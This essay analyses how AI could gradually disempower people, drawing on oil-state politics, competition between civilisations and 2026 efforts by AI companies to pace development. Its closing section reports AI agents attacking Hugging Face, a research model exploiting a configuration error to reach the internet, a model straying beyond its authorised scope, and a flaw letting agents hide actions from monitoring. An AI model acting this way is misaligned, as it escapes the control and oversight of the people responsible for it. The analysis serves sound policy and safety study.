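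The best-known statistical evidence is Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. It found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and several other differences. Ross argued that this was partly because governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less of a say, and partly because they can spend more on police and soldiers.

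Other researchers doubted that oil was the cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no long-run tendency for a country to become less democratic as it came to rely more on oil or minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only from about the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the profit. If that is right, the effect depends on who controls the revenue. A government that taxed AI heavily or owned the data centres would resemble an oil state more closely than one that left the profits with thousands of private shareholders.

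Norway shows that large oil revenues need not ruin a democracy. It had competitive elections, independent courts and an honest civil service before it found large oil fields in 1969. The government saves most of its oil income in a fund that invests abroad and is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a fiscal guideline, it should normally spend no more of the fund each year than the expected real return, estimated at 3%. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive large amounts of easy money if they are in place first. Most rich democracies already have such institutions as AI arrives.

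But Norway has always needed its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes, and the country relies on them as teachers, soldiers and engineers. Its experience is therefore better evidence about a government with extra income than about one that could run the country without its citizens.

The comparison also suggests that people might lose their political voice without becoming poor. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care, subsidised housing and many well-paid government jobs, though neither lets them vote the ruler out. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population in both countries, receive far less. A government funded by AI revenue might similarly provide for a favoured group, especially one that was useful or dangerous to it, and neglect everyone else.

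### When people cannot afford what they need

Absolute disempowerment would require more than a government that stops listening to its people. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) describes one way it could happen. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI might eventually do nearly all tasks, leaving workers with no other work to move to.

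The economist Thomas Malthus thought that population would grow until workers earned barely enough to survive. Kulveit and colleagues report a warning from Korinek and Stiglitz that AI could bring this problem back, because companies can copy AI workers far faster than human populations grow. If an AI worker costs $5,000 a year in chips and electricity, no employer has reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. A person who needs $12,000 a year for food, rent and heating can't live on $5,000. Cheaper goods would help only if they included the things she needs, and more AI workers might push up the price of land and energy.

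This need not leave everyone without a job, since people could work for less than an AI or find something that they do relatively well. But a job may pay less than it costs to live. The fall in wages might not give early warning, either. A later model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh inspired a scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* in which wages first rise, because people can do more with AI's help, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Voters might see little reason to act until they were about to lose most of their bargaining power.

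People with another income would not be made destitute by any of this. An annual payment of $20,000, which the winners of an AI race could easily afford, would cover the $12,000 in this example. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore add a political danger, which is that people who have lost their economic power may be too weak to protect their property rights.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

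Human income would not necessarily end with wages. Many people already receive income from pensions, houses and shares. If everyone owned part of the AI economy, automation could make them all rich without making them depend on officials. Christiano made a similar point about shareholders of companies with obedient AI.

Ownership is very unequal, however. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. Many of them own no shares, and an Indian farmer's small plot gives him no claim on the profits of an American data centre. Capital would protect most people only if somebody gave them more of it while its current owners could still be persuaded or outvoted.

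Even people who own capital may lose power if the economy changes quickly. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gives the example of England's landed aristocrats. The aristocrats owned most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began, but entrepreneurs who built factories gained much of the new wealth and influence.

A retired teacher who owns shares could face the same problem. If her shares grow by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%, after ten years they will be worth 63% more, but 88% less relative to the economy. She may be happy with that if she wants clothes and medicine that AI makes cheaper. But if land prices have risen as fast as the economy, she can buy only about an eighth as much land as before.

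She could try to keep up by buying an index fund, which holds a small part of many companies. But in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author of the paper replied that it is hard to index an economy in the middle of such a transformation. An ordinary fund can't buy shares in a private company, and much of the company's growth might happen before it goes public. A government fund that took a stake in every large AI company would do better. It could be modeled on Norway's fund, though citizens would then depend on the government to manage it honestly.

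### Votes and rights without economic leverage

People often keep rights long after they stop being useful to the state. Retired people receive pensions, and many countries support people with severe disabilities who have never been able to work. These policies would be hard to explain if states gave people only what they earned. Courts also protect property regardless of what its owner contributes to the economy.

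A defender of the economic argument can explain some of this. Pensioners vote, and younger workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. Disabled people have relatives who vote and work. In each case, most of the people who pay still have influence and can imagine needing the same help. If AI replaced nearly everyone, people would be asking for support from the owners of AI, few of whom would expect to need it themselves.

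Animals are perhaps the purest case, since they can't vote, strike or own anything. Many countries have laws against cruelty to them, so compassion can achieve something on its own. But industrial farms in these countries keep billions of animals in crowded conditions because it makes meat cheaper. Compassion has protected animals much better when people had to give up little to protect them.

Humans would start from a far stronger position than animals. In a democracy they are the whole electorate, and they can pass laws while they still have economic power. A majority that loses its jobs over ten years can vote in several elections to tax AI, acquire shares in it or place the army's AI under the courts' authority. Minorities that had to wait for sympathetic outsiders never had that opportunity. But those laws would help only if the people commanding the army's AI obeyed them.

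### What the critics say

Davidson challenges the argument more broadly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that the risk of gradual disempowerment is about a tenth of the risk of an extreme concentration of power, or of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that served them well might handle difficult problems better, giving them more control over the results.

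Davidson seems right that people can hand over decisions without losing control, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon operate. But the patient can ask another surgeon for advice, refuse the operation and sue if something goes wrong. People who hand decisions to AI keep effective control only if they can still take those decisions back without suffering more harm than they can bear. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about why they might lose that ability, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

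Davidson also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerged. A coup might be over in days, but a slow decline in wages or political influence leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect warning signs to be less useful, because the economy may look healthy throughout and those who gain from AI will use their growing wealth to oppose change. On both accounts, much depends on whether people notice the problem while they still have some power.

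*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably questions an assumption behind several gradual scenarios, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of angry voters might elect governments that restrict AI, or unrest might disrupt the building of chip factories and data centres. These scenarios can therefore happen only if people lose power fast enough that they can't stop the technology, but not so obviously that they try to stop it early.

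Other critics think obedient AI would largely solve the problem, because a wise AI adviser would warn anyone who was about to lose all power. Shulman took a similar view of the production web. These critics accept that AI which served only an organisation's mission could be dangerous, but they doubt that people with faithful advisers would never ask whether they were at risk, or would ignore the answer.

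A co-author replied that companies and other institutions, rather than individuals, develop and run most AI. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry will help the ministry survive and grow, whether or not this is good for citizens. Institutions may also be less inclined to serve people than their record suggests, because until now they have had to rely on them. On this view, people could lose power even if AI always obeyed its developer.

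He also wondered who would be asking for advice and what they could do with it. An AI might tell a citizen that her country is on a dangerous path and needs radical reform. But it may refuse to help her achieve that reform if its developer has trained it to avoid anything that could destabilise a government. The same training would not stop a prime minister's AI from helping him stay in office.

The critics' proposal overlaps with the paper's own recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues favour AI delegates that would argue faithfully for individual people and keep up with automated negotiations. Such a delegate could tell a government exactly what a citizen wants. To make the government listen, the citizen would still need some power over it, such as a vote, a legal right or a share of the revenue that they could withhold.

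Another objection is that none of this is new, since companies already evade laws and rich people already buy political influence. One author accepted that gradual disempowerment can be seen as continuing older trends, though he disputed that AI had so far played little part in them. He said his co-author David Duvenaud puts more weight on the point at which people become redundant. The historical evidence on taxation and armies fits Duvenaud's version better, because it suggests that people had bargaining power as long as rulers needed them and might lose much of it once rulers no longer do.

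### How much depends on rivals

A state with no foreign rivals could still stop needing its people. If AI provided its revenue, policed its cities and ran its ministries, a strike would have little effect. Most of the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore applies to a state on its own, including a world state. Some reasons for adopting AI would also remain, since automated officials are cheaper than human ones and don't take bribes or build up power of their own.

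*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's claim that foreign competition makes rulers demand more from their subjects. It argues that leaders try to maximise their resources however much foreign competition they face, because they also compete for power at home. If so, peace between states would not stop officials from choosing to get their income from AI instead of from people who can object.

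Rivalry matters more to whether a state could choose differently. A government with no rivals could keep human judges, pay them well and accept slower growth without being overtaken. One that feared its neighbour would be under pressure to copy whatever made the neighbour stronger. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Their argument needs the fourth and fifth premises (that no leader can usefully stop alone and that no agreement stops the process) mainly to explain why a country that saw the danger would go ahead anyway.

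Rivalry between states can also protect people. A government that mistreats its scientists may lose them to a competitor, and dissidents can flee to another state. AI would weaken the first protection, since a state that no longer needs human scientists loses little when they leave. Dissidents could still flee as long as some other state was willing to take them in, but under a single world state they would have nowhere to go.

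## Whether rivals that keep serving people fall behind in the long run

A government tempted to copy a ruthless neighbour has to judge how much it would lose by refusing. If human judges and generous pensions slowed its growth only slightly, it could keep both and remain about as strong as its rivals. Premise 4, that human leaders cannot opt out alone, would then be false in the long run, even if opting out looked dangerous at first. Since the 1990s several writers have tried to estimate this loss, often by thinking about futures so distant that civilisations compete for other stars.

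### What has to keep up

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children do none of the guarding, but the guard's work serves the parents' values. The children can be safe even if the parents couldn't stop a burglar themselves.

Carlsmith is sure that human labour will eventually lose to AI in almost every kind of work. He points out that people who expect customers always to want human priests or poets are assuming that those customers will be humans who still have money to spend. A country that wanted people to do most of its work for ever would have to limit competition severely.

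People with human values could still compete if AI did the work for them. Carlsmith describes a future in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, fights off threats and brings back resources for its owner to spend as she likes. He finds this picture strange and doubts many of its details, but he uses it to isolate a harder question about whether AI that works for good values would do as well as equally capable AI that works for other values. Even if every AI obeyed its owner, some owners might have an advantage because they want things that take fewer resources to pursue or that make them more willing to fight.

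A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition usually rewards goodness, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A business that wants only staples and another that wants only paper clips could trade with each other very profitably without making any person better off.

### Why agreement cures only some competition

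An arms race is a coordination failure, since both countries would prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things. Carlsmith calls such contests negative-sum. The natural solution is an agreement, which may be hard to reach, but nobody wants it to fail. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

Competition can also favour bad values without harming everyone. A government that will lie, exploit prisoners or let civilians starve has options that a more scrupulous one rejects. If those options work, the ruthless government gains from the contest and has less reason to end it. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's essay on destructive competition, doesn't separate this problem clearly enough from competition that harms everyone.

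Suppose both problems occur together. Two governments compete for unclaimed resources worth 90, and the struggle destroys a third of them. The ruthless government wins 45 of the remaining 60, and the scrupulous one gets 15. Both would do better under a treaty that gave the ruthless government 55 and the scrupulous one 35. The treaty would save the 30 that the struggle would have destroyed, but the ruthless government would still get the larger share, because it would have won more than its rival in a struggle.

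### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) assumes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. This resembles a proof about board games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player in such a game cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

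Suppose people with good values own 99% of the world's resources and a ruthless group owns 1%. The others can divide into 99 groups of that size and copy whatever the ruthless group does to increase its share. All 100 groups should then grow about equally fast, so the ruthless group should still have about 1% at the end. The reasoning applies just as well to ruthless people with obedient AI.

Even if the assumption is true, it protects people only in proportion to what they already own, so a worker without savings would still depend on the goodwill of shareholders and governments.

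Christiano describes several ways the assumption could fail. Most obviously, engineers might not learn how to make AI serve human aims, so people could not use AI as effectively as their rivals. Other problems would remain even if AI were obedient. Human bodies are fragile, so a rival that cares little about casualties can threaten to poison a city's water, and people who do care can't make an equally frightening threat in return. People's values may also drift over time, so that their descendants use the influence they inherit for something else.

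People may also lose influence through impatience, because those who care less about the distant future than their rivals do will spend more now and own less later. Christiano thinks this may give patient rivals a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics of the competition. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time loss might deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worries that some people won't try to copy successful strategies, and will instead hand their resources to an AI with different goals because they think it's a good idea at the time.

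Wei Dai's deeper objection was that an AI that respects its owner's choices will also respect her mistakes, including the common one of rejecting a strategy because she does not understand it. Christiano answered that she doesn't need to choose the strategy and can ask for something much broader, such as making money while keeping her in control of the company and its profits.

That answer saves the strategy-stealing assumption by handing more decisions to AI. The owner keeps up with her rivals because she no longer has to understand what her company does. Directors lose effective control in the same way in the second branch of the argument. Her broad instruction protects her only if the AI can tell what real control would mean to her and preserves it even when that is expensive.

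Carlsmith gives other reasons why good values might be a handicap. Some people refuse to lie or steal even when doing so would give them an advantage. The most competitive way to run a society might involve tyranny or great suffering, which a decent government would regard as a loss in itself. Good actors may stop to think about whether a plan is wrong, while others go ahead. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. Carlsmith thinks liberal democracy's competitive success over the last century, which its defenders often cite, is a short record from which to judge every possible political system.

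Some of these traits can also help. A government that keeps its promises will find allies more easily than one that breaks them, and a cautious company avoids disasters that ruin reckless ones. Carlsmith concedes that his case is easier to make because he can choose which bad values to compare with good ones. Some possible set of values probably does have an advantage over decent ones, but this alone doesn't show that such values will appear or that anyone powerful will hold them.

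### What it costs to serve people

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that good values would barely slow an expanding civilisation. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise the universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the other wants only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and then start using its resources to support good lives.

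In the meantime, its self-replicating probes need only carry an instruction to do this later. They already need to store enormous amounts of information to navigate and build new probes, so the instruction might add one part in a billion. The storage is a small part of a probe's mass, and Shulman suggests the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random accidents, such as collisions with meteorites, would matter far more.

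The plan depends on probes still following their instructions after billions of years. Shulman thinks this is realistic because computers can compare copies of their data and correct errors, whereas living things accumulate mutations. Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of space colonisation Shulman was answering, accepted that such a strategy could work but said it required a lot of foresight and self-control.

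People on Earth, however, can't wait for food until a war or a race is over, so a bloc of countries that looks after them has to spend resources on them throughout. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose two blocs start at the same size, and each grows at a rate proportional to the share of its output it reinvests. One reinvests everything. The other spends a share *f* on its people and reinvests the rest. When the first bloc has grown by a factor of *G*, the second has grown by *G* to the power 1 − *f*, so its size relative to its rival is *G* to the power −*f*.

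| Share spent on people | Rival has grown 100-fold | Rival has grown a millionfold | Rival has grown a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 95% | 87% | 76% |
| **10%** | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| **50%** | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If a bloc reinvests everything it produces and grows a millionfold, a rival that spends 1% of its output on its people will end up 87% as large, but one that spends 10% will end up only a quarter as large. The world now consumes about three-quarters of what it produces, and a bloc that kept doing so would end up about 1/30,000 as large. If both blocs spent some of their output on their people, only the difference between the two shares would matter.

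The bloc falls much less far behind if it pays its people a fixed amount instead of a fixed share of its output. Suppose it spends 10% of its output on them in the first year and pays the same sum every year after that. As its economy grows, that sum becomes a smaller share of output, and the bloc ends up 90% as large as its rival instead of 25%. The bloc may therefore be able to afford a decent life for everyone even in a fierce competition.

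But like the retired teacher with her shares, people on a fixed income could buy less each year if the price of land or energy rose as fast as total output. To keep them as well off as before, the bloc would have to pay them more as it grew, and the cost would move back towards the figures in the table.

Whether these gaps would decide a conflict depends on how large an advantage the attacker needs. Under an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. By that rule, a bloc at 87% of its rival's size would be safe, while one at 25% could lose unless it had allies or its rival had to keep forces elsewhere. The rule comes from battles between human armies, so it is a poor guide to a war fought with AI, but it suggests why a 75% gap is much more dangerous than a 13% gap.

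A bloc that is only slightly smaller than its rival can still be dangerously behind in technology. Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings. If output doubles every year, a bloc that spends 1% on its people reaches that size about ten weeks after its rival, and one that spends 10% takes more than two extra years. A ten-week lead would rarely decide a war today, but it might if the rival could use a discovery made in that time to build a weapon that disabled the other side's defences.

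The delay becomes more dangerous if an economy's growth rate rises as it gets larger, as in the equation Tom Davidson used to study whether one country could outgrow the rest. With a share of 1%, the bloc would still need only about 1% more time to reach any given size. But when its rival had grown a millionfold, the bloc would have grown only a hundredfold, so the rival would briefly be 10,000 times as large. Much would depend on whether the rival could win a war in those few weeks, before physical limits slowed its growth and the bloc caught up.

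### What evolution might remove

Shulman's civilisation keeps its aims while it competes, but Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" questions whether competition would allow this. He argues that without some overall control, evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about.

In one of his scenarios, people have become computer programs and replace parts of their own minds with specialised modules that work better. Someone might buy a module for arithmetic, then others for planning or conversation. Each makes her more productive, but the final collection of modules may no longer be conscious. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing but work. Humour, art, play and friendship may have helped our ancestors survive or find mates, but future competition might favour minds that work constantly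 for tiny increases in output.

Art and play could survive if they remained useful for showing off talent, but Bostrom doubts they would be needed for this, since advanced minds may have more direct ways to prove their abilities. He also argues that in some conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which traits spread through evolution, for instance by taxing the minds that compete most ruthlessly and supporting those that live well. A country that adopted such a policy alone would burden its own economy, so the remedy requires agreement between countries or a single world authority.

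Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the argument to space colonization. Settlers travel from star to star, build up a colony and send out ships to start new ones. Hanson argues that if the front of this expansion has moved far enough, the settlers there must be those whose strategies keep them at the front, whatever anyone wanted at the beginning.

Suppose each colony at the front could found two new colonies and still keep pace. Some settlers could then settle for one successful descendant and use the spare resources to travel sooner or farther. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until nobody has anything left to give up for speed. By then, a colony at the front may launch a million ships, but on average only one survives to found another colony.

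Settlers also spend heavily on tougher ships. In Hanson's model, if only one ordinary ship in a trillion survives the journey, doubling a ship's toughness raises the odds to one in a million, and doubling it again raises them to one in a thousand. Resources that might have supported comfortable lives therefore go into better shields and more ships. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns all the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks behind. Any settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

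Hanson suggests that a similar analysis might apply to companies that colonise new concepts and designs. The comparison helps because nobody owns an undiscovered drug or an untested chip design, so a company that pauses to benefit the public may lose it to a rival. But courts can protect a discovery once someone has made it, and governments can change the reward for making it. Neither is possible for the stars in his model, where whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

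Hanson's conclusion also depends on settlers having different or changeable values, enough independence to act on them, and enough time for selection to work. His model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend a star. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson gives politics a larger role, arguing that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

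Hanson's argument is also weaker if there are few generations of settlers. His settlers make many short journeys, and each stop gives selection another chance to favour speed. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlers who travel much farther at a time would go through few generations, so competition within the civilisation might lead to different strategies. If a civilisation sent probes directly to distant galaxies, its aims would have little opportunity to evolve. Shulman points out that because space is expanding, settlers can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, so even the fastest have limited time to leave the others behind.

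### Rivals that only want to grow

Most ruthless actors want resources for some purpose, so they have a reason not to waste them. This is true even of an AI that wants to turn the universe into paper clips. Carlsmith therefore considers rivals with what he calls "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In his example, such a rival reaches a galaxy and burns almost all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner, which would seem absurd to anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else.

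Two ordinary civilisations can agree to expand more slowly and save fuel. A locust-like rival would gain nothing from that treaty by its own standards, because it wants to waste the fuel. Carlsmith compares cooperating with it to cooperating with a leopard. Such a rival might also like weapons for their own sake, in which case its neighbours could not end an arms race by offering to disarm.

The danger depends on how much faster a civilisation can travel by burning resources. If two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and one travels 1% faster, it can catch up within about 1,000 light-years and then surround the other. With Shulman's difference of one part in a trillion, it would need about 10 trillion light-years, far more than the distance to the farthest galaxies either could reach. Shulman also expects the happier civilisation to burn resources at first if this helps it claim many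 more. It would stop when few unclaimed galaxies remained, because extra speed would then gain it almost nothing. The locust-like civilisation would keep burning resources, but its advantage would be small by then.

A locust-like rival can emerge without anyone designing it, because people and organisations often come to value the means to an end as though it were the end. A director who first wanted growth to fund medical research may eventually care more about growth than the research, and her company may then do better than one that still pays for the research. Carlsmith sees pressure in this direction throughout any competition, so many companies and governments could become partly locust-like long before any became completely so.

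Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a world full of such rivals would be worthless. They would need to be intelligent, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world might be full of conscious beings. It might also be more varied than a world of identical paper clips. He still thinks it could be really bad, perhaps as mixed as nature is now, and that the risk is too great to leave the outcome to competition. The people in the second branch would have no influence whether or not the minds that replaced them were conscious, so it would make little difference to them.

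### Whether a smaller bloc would survive

Falling behind is much less serious if a weaker side can defend itself. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space in most respects. On that view, leaving locust-like rivals completely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average, because in most cases everyone else could hold on to what they had. The main reason to expect defence to be easier is that an attacker has to carry its weapons across the distance between stars, while the defender can use everything in its own solar system.

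Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about wars that nobody has fought. The commenter agreed that precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be harder, and also for as long as nobody knew whether it was. Defences might not work at all against some threats. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, in which a change in the lowest-energy state of space would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If anyone could trigger this, even a tiny group could destroy its larger neighbours, and people would have to watch for it everywhere.

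On Earth, distance offers far less protection. Two rival countries may share a border, sell each other essential goods and use software from the same companies. A weaker country could defend its territory and still depend on its rival for chips, or lose its voters' trust to a more persuasive AI. It might also be shut out of resources that nobody owns yet. Its people would escape conquest but could have less and less influence over what happens outside their borders.

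Critch expects groups that care only about power to win early, long before it matters that supporting people will eventually take few resources. The reinvestment illustration shows when he would be right. Suppose one bloc keeps people involved in its important decisions and doubles its output every year, while its rival lets AI decide and doubles every six months. After three years the first has grown 8-fold and the second 64-fold. If the first bloc then found a way to grow as fast as its rival while keeping human control, the rival would remain eight times as large and could win a war, according to the rule of thumb about attackers.

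A difference this large comes from slower decisions, which Shulman's argument doesn't cover. His civilisation can postpone happy lives until the competition ends, and a government can pay pensions out of growing profits. But a government can't postpone human review of a decision until after the decision takes effect. The reply to premise 4 is therefore stronger for spending on people than for keeping effective control. A bloc might feed and house everyone without falling far behind, yet still have to let AI make most of its choices.

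Critch's argument requires the early advantage to be large and to last for several doublings. Evidence from software companies shows that firms gain by reducing human checks, but the gains so far are much smaller than a doubling of a whole economy's growth rate. Nobody has measured the early advantage for countries. If it were only a few per cent, the more humane bloc would have plenty of time to copy what worked.

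Different contests also reward different strengths. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A bloc that automated its industry recklessly might grow fastest in peacetime and then collapse when a hidden fault spread through its systems, while a slower rival whose engineers understood their machines could recover. Leaders who opt out of part of the race may therefore be giving up less than the current rankings suggest, provided they survive until their other strengths matter.

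### The price of stopping such competitors

If some values do have a competitive advantage, people with better values may have to prevent the competition. Carlsmith writes that this could require an authority to forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or to limit space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military build-ups. He compares this to Cronus in Greek myth, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

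The authority would need extraordinary foresight to recognise dangerous competitors while they were still weak, when they might look like any other new company or political movement. Selection would also continue inside the authority, since officials who were better at gathering power would tend to rise. And the authority would have to let people learn and change their minds, while somehow telling this apart from the drift in values it was meant to prevent.

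Even an authority that succeeded might do great harm. Carlsmith mentions totalitarian rule and less dramatic failures, such as a monopoly that keeps out newcomers and gradually stops learning. He warns that people who support central control usually picture their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values.

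An audience member said this sounded like the limits that liberal democracies already place on capitalism. Carlsmith agreed that his first answer is not far from that, and that it comes down to the right mix of control from above and freedom from below. Laws against fraud and child labour, for example, stop companies from gaining an advantage in ways that most people consider unacceptable, but leave them free to compete on price and quality.

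Those laws work because a government can punish every company in its territory, but no government can do this to rival governments. A coalition could restrain its own members, but it would then be weaker against anyone who refused to join. To remove that danger, it would need the power to find and stop a ruthless competitor anywhere in the world. Its leaders would hold much the same power as the winner in the first branch, and the people under them would have to rely on whatever limits they had placed on that power beforehand.

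## Whether agreements or deterrence can stop the competition

A world authority with the power to stop every ruthless competitor would itself be dangerous, so it matters whether rivals can restrain each other without one. Premise 5 is that no agreement among them will both come in time and last. AI companies and the American and Chinese governments took steps towards restraint in 2026, and their record is the best test of the premise so far.

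### What an agreement needs

Rivals who agree to hold back need a way to detect cheating and a penalty that hurts the cheater, and each must gain more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. Suppose racing in secret for a year would earn a company $10 billion, and inspectors would have a one-in-four chance of catching it. A fine of more than $40 billion would then deter the company.

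No court can fine a state in this way, so the usual penalty between states is the end of the truce. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each rival gets 3 per round if both hold back, a lone racer gets 4, and each gets 2 if both race. If a rival values each round four-fifths as much as the one before, holding back for ever is worth 15. A rival that cheats gets 4 per round until inspectors catch it and 2 per round afterwards. That is worth less than 15 if the inspectors have more than a 25% chance of catching it in any given round, so even fairly poor inspections could sustain such a truce.

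But this works only if the victim can still punish a cheat it catches late. In a race to build AI, a few hidden rounds might give the cheat a lead that nobody can challenge. If each round carried a 25% chance of detection, the cheat would have a 42% chance of getting through three rounds unnoticed. Inspectors would need about an 80% chance of catching it each round to bring that below 1%, and inspections would have to be better still if AI improved faster.

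A leader and a follower also want different things from a truce. If everyone stops where they are, the leader keeps its lead, so the follower may refuse to sign. Letting the follower catch up first would mean the leader gives up that lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that coordinated pacing would give American developers more time for safety work while the United States keeps its lead. That argument might persuade an American senator, but it gives the Chinese government a reason to refuse unless the deal offers China something else.

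### Companies that held back alone

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy is an example of premise 4, since Anthropic would not stop alone if stopping meant falling behind. By Epoch AI's count, the typical lead between models since 2024 has lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic might seldom have a lead it considers significant.

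Later in the year, some companies held back anyway. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had moved this training into the offline environments that OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

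These decisions bound only OpenAI, which said that the September pause hurt it competitively, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes. The pause left the pace of other leading companies much as it was. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The Financial Times reported on 29 November that the new head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster release of Gemini models partly to AI's help in building them, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google and Anthropic had probably planned their releases long before, so the releases are not evidence that they were exploiting OpenAI's pause.

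Outsiders could check only some of what OpenAI did. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined its internal systems in a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

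Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

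*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how anyone could know that this delay happened, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. But it also mentions that the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the post accepts that the company postponed something. Securities law was a better check in this case than anything in the company's safety policies, although it covers only what a company chooses or has to tell investors.

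This record weakens the strictest version of premise 4, because two leading companies gave up some weeks of progress in close competition and neither collapsed. The record fits a milder version rather well, in which a leader can survive losing weeks but not years. Both companies also kept selling their products. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the middle of the period when it was holding back its next model.

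Anthropic's proposals roughly indicate how much more it would do if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei wants Congress to bar developers from using a new frontier model to improve the next one for 60 to 90 days after training. Acting alone, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, which Amodei calls an experiment, but it may also be easier to propose a strict law than to comply with one.

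Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days and each model does much of the research for its successor. Waiting 14 days before using each new model would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and waiting 90 days would lengthen it by at most 75%. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the 90-day wait could lengthen it back to 120. Waiting periods therefore have the largest effect when AI improves itself fastest, which is when a lead is most likely to become permanent. The actual delay would be smaller because the company could keep using its older model during the wait.

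The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that a 14-day wait for each new generation of AI is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI was building its own successors, it would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, an assumption he considers optimistic. The waits would then total 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

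### Pledges that rivals share

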